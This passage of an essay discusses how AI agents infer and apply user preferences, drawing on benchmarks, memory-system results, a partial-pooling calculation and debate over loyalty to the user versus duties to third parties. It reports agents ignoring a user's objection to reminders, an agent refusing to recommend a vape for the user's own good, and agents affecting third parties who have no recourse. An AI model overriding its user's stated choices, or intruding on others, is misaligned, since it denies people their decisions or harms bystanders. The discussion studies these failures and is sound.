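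Larger and newer models have the same habit. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), published in the same month, contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user's preference and request stay the same but the preference suits only one of the two. In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee and asks what to order at a market. In the second situation, the credit on the user's wristband covers only coffee from the urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn when it could choose from four replies, but when it wrote its own, it began "Skip the urn" and suggested going to another shop later.

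All eight models usually did this, using the preference in both situations in 71% (GPT-6 Astra) to 92% (Grok 4.6) of the pairs. They got both answers right in only 4–18%. A stricter prompt lowered Astra's 71% to 54%. These preferences were about coffee and films rather than tone, and the answers went to the user, so the percentages don't carry over to letters. But they give no reason to think the problem reported in BenchPreS has gone away by itself.

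### Four months of corrections

Many of a user's preferences concern how the agent deals with her, such as how often it asks for confirmation, how much it explains and whether it contacts her unprompted. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted these interaction preferences into 14 kinds with 31 possible settings and tested whether four models could infer them from hints. Seeing a sample of past interaction raised the models' average score for matching the user's preference by 18.5%, from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5. The gain ranged from 4% for Kimi K2 to 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. Another model played the users, and the four tested models also served as judges, although five volunteers who rated a small sample broadly agreed with them.

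PrefIx made the task easier by giving the model the relevant history. An agent that has worked for someone for months has to find the relevant remark among conversations about trains and invoices. The same researchers built MemPABench to test this. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its four simulated users, who are modelled on television characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office* and disguised so that an agent can't recognise them. Each user has 99 sessions with the agent over four months. Each also has 14 preferences, with one setting for work and one for private life, and changes five of these 28 settings during that time. The users reveal their preferences only by reacting when the agent does something they like or dislike.

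The researchers combined four language models with four kinds of memory. File memory keeps a written summary that the model reads in full every time. The other three store past exchanges, or notes on them, and search for the ones that resemble the user's latest message.

| Memory | Correct setting | Correct for both work and private life | Correct both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
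| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Simple search | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Told the answer | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

The third column covers only preferences that differ between work and private life, and the last column covers only those that changed. Random choice would get 45.2% of the settings right, so three of the four memory systems were almost useless for this purpose.

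Agents that relied on simple search failed because they looked for memories resembling the current request. A request to book a room resembles earlier booking requests, not "anything going out to someone else needs to be run past me first", which one user said after the agent sent a text without asking. In a sample of final tests, search retrieved an applicable preference in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for file memory. In one case, the user had objected to an unprompted reminder. Search retrieved the reminder but not the objection, and the agent chose to send more reminders.

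When memory supplies nothing useful, a model falls back on its default habits. Most of the wrong choices about differing and changed preferences matched what the same model did with no memory. These habits can persist even when the model identifies the right setting. The models chose the correct setting when told to be brief, to keep their reasoning to themselves, to recommend a single option, or to ask for missing details in one of two particular ways, but then followed it only 60% of the time, compared with 95% for other settings. One model chose to hide its reasoning, then gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day". *Know It, Act on It* (2026) found a similar gap in 16 systems, which often recalled a preference accurately but acted on it poorly. If an organiser asks for one-line reports and keeps getting three paragraphs, the agent may be recalling the request correctly but failing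 to follow it.

### Work habits in private life

File memory raised the share of correct settings by almost ten points but seems to have made the agents worse at keeping work and private life apart. That decline, from 21.8% to 14.4%, is uncertain because it rests on 18 preferences and the margin of error includes no change. Agents also took the right setting for one context and used it in the other in 26.9% of cases with file memory, compared with 6.0% without memory, which is a clearer sign of spillover.

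In a private session, one user asked the agent to deal with one task at a time. The summary in file memory recorded this as a general rule, without the context in which the user had asked for it. At work the same user wanted all topics handled together, but three of the four models still handled them one at a time.

Sorting stored memories under headings slightly reduces how often unrelated ones affect a model's answers. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, used headings such as health, finance and employment and let the sorting model add others. Across seven models, unrelated memories had affected 56% of answers on average, and the headings cut this by 8.8 points without making the models miss more of the useful ones. Showing the model only memories that closely resembled the question cut it to 24%, but the failure rate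 on questions that needed a memory rose from 23% to 71%. Headings work best when a memory clearly belongs under one of them, which isn't the case for memories of a hydrologist who was a stranger in March and a friend by June.

### Two corrections or twenty

An agent can also overfit, which means inferring too much from too little evidence. The usual remedy is partial pooling, which combines evidence about one person with evidence about people in general and gives more weight to the evidence about that person as it accumulates.

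Say that users wait three days on average before reminding someone, and that their individual averages vary with a standard deviation of one day. The organiser has corrected the agent's proposed reminders, and her corrections average one day. Each correction is a noisy guide to her usual preference, with a standard deviation of 1.5 days, because sometimes she is in a hurry. After n corrections, the best estimate of her preferred interval is:

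**3 + w × (1 − 3), where w = n / (n + 1.5²/1²) = n / (n + 2.25)**

| Corrections | Weight on her own corrections (w) | Estimated interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 days |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.4 days |
| 2 | 0.47 | 2.1 days |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.6 days |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.2 days |

After two corrections, the agent moves its estimate about halfway from the general average towards what her corrections suggest, because someone who normally waits two days could easily have been in a hurry twice. This partial pooling gives a typical error of 0.73 days, compared with one day if the agent used the general average for every user and 1.06 days if it took the two corrections at face value. After twenty corrections, pooling makes little difference.

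The same method can limit how much a user's corrections about work affect how the agent handles her private life, and vice versa. The agent keeps a separate estimate for each, and bases both on her overall average until it has enough corrections to separate them.

Pooling a user's corrections with the general average works badly when the user changes her mind. Suppose an organiser's first twenty corrections set an average wait of one day before a reminder. Then a reminder offends a speaker, and her next two corrections are both four days. Pooling all 22 with the general average gives 1.4 days, so the agent will keep reminding people far too soon. If it discards the old corrections and pools only the two new ones with the general average, it gets 3.5 days. The agent should give recent corrections more weight, and if the organiser says she wants to wait longer from now on, it should follow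 that instruction instead of the average.

Partial pooling doesn't help the hydrologist either. After twenty corrections, the agent can estimate very accurately how long the organiser likes to wait. If the hydrologist would like five days, each correction has moved the agent further from what he wants. The agent could make a separate estimate for him, from his own replies and those of similar people, but it would then have two good estimates, 1.2 days for her and 5 for him, and no rule for choosing between them. Weighting them equally gives 3.1 days, while counting her wishes twice as heavily as his gives 2.5. No number of corrections or replies can supply the right weights, because they depend on what the two people owe each other.

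### Whose expectation should count

One answer is that the agent works for the organiser and should do as she likes. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that developers have mostly built agents to help the person they are talking to. When an agent phones a company about a customer's bill, however, it is talking to the other side and has to stay loyal to the customer who sent it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) reaches a similar view from the legal rules on people who act for others, and proposes training agents to be loyal except where that would break the law. On this view, if the organiser wants reminders sent after a day, the agent should send them, and it is up to her whether to risk any ill feeling.

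Loyalty in this sense has limits. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) takes five duties from the law of agency: loyalty, staying within one's authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Candour rules out false statements on the user's behalf, so the agent may not tell the hydrologist that the programme closes tomorrow if it doesn't. A loyal agent might also put the user's interests ahead of her impatience, and wait because she will want the hydrologist to speak again. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) discusses this possibility and the worry that an agent may not respect a user's right to decide if it overrides their stated wishes for their own good, for example by refusing to recommend a vape.

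Loyalty to the user protects only recipients whom the user will need again. An organiser who wants a single favour from a stranger loses almost nothing by pestering him, and strangers are the people agents can most easily contact in bulk. The law will rarely stop her, and the stranger has nowhere to complain. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed materials about AI agents and found 30 items with clear effects on third parties. In these items, those third parties rarely had notice, standing, or any way to challenge what the agent had done.

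A second answer is to treat the recipient's norms as limits. The agent follows the user's preferences within those limits, but she can't tell it to exceed them, just as she can't tell a taxi driver to drive on the pavement. This protects strangers even when the user doesn't need anything from them, and software can enforce some of the limits, such as a cap on reminders.

But some expectations don't deserve protection. Suppose a tenant's boiler has broken and the landlord regards a second reminder as insolent. An agent that followed the landlord's norm would leave its user without heating. People with power over others can often hold them to the most demanding expectations, so a rule that always defers to the recipient will tend to favour the powerful. To avoid this, the agent has to distinguish a landlord, who owes the tenant a working boiler, from a hydrologist, who owes the organiser nothing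 until he accepts. But that requires the agent to judge who owes what to whom.

If the agent has to judge anyway, it could weigh both sides each time. It would count the recipient's irritation as part of the harm of intruding in Horvitz's threshold, and compare that harm with what the user stands to gain. The same rule can handle both the boiler and the invitation. Balancing also suits a broader idea of alignment as an arrangement between an AI system, its user, its developer and society, which *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) attributes to Gabriel and Keeling. However, that arrangement includes the hydrologist only as a small part of society.

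The problem with balancing is that the agent would do the weighing when its judgement is least reliable. Jang's models leaned towards the user's preferences when they were about to write an answer, and deadlines had a similar effect in the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues. Training may push models further in that direction. For instance, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) teaches a model from users' judgements how to apply stored memories, and a model trained that way on letters would learn what senders like to send. The user also couldn't predict the outcome of the weighing, and the recipient couldn't check it.

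It therefore seems best to limit by default how often an agent writes, when it writes and whom else it involves, while letting the user decide how blunt to be. If the recipient owes her something, she may loosen these limits, but she should have to tell the agent explicitly, because she is more likely than the agent to know about the boiler.

The agent can then use everything it has learned about the organiser without imposing her habits on the hydrologist. It can remind her two co-organisers after a day, if they are used to her and don't mind. With the hydrologist, it waits until the fourth day to send a reminder, uses his title and leaves out the emojis. It tells the organiser in one line what it has done.
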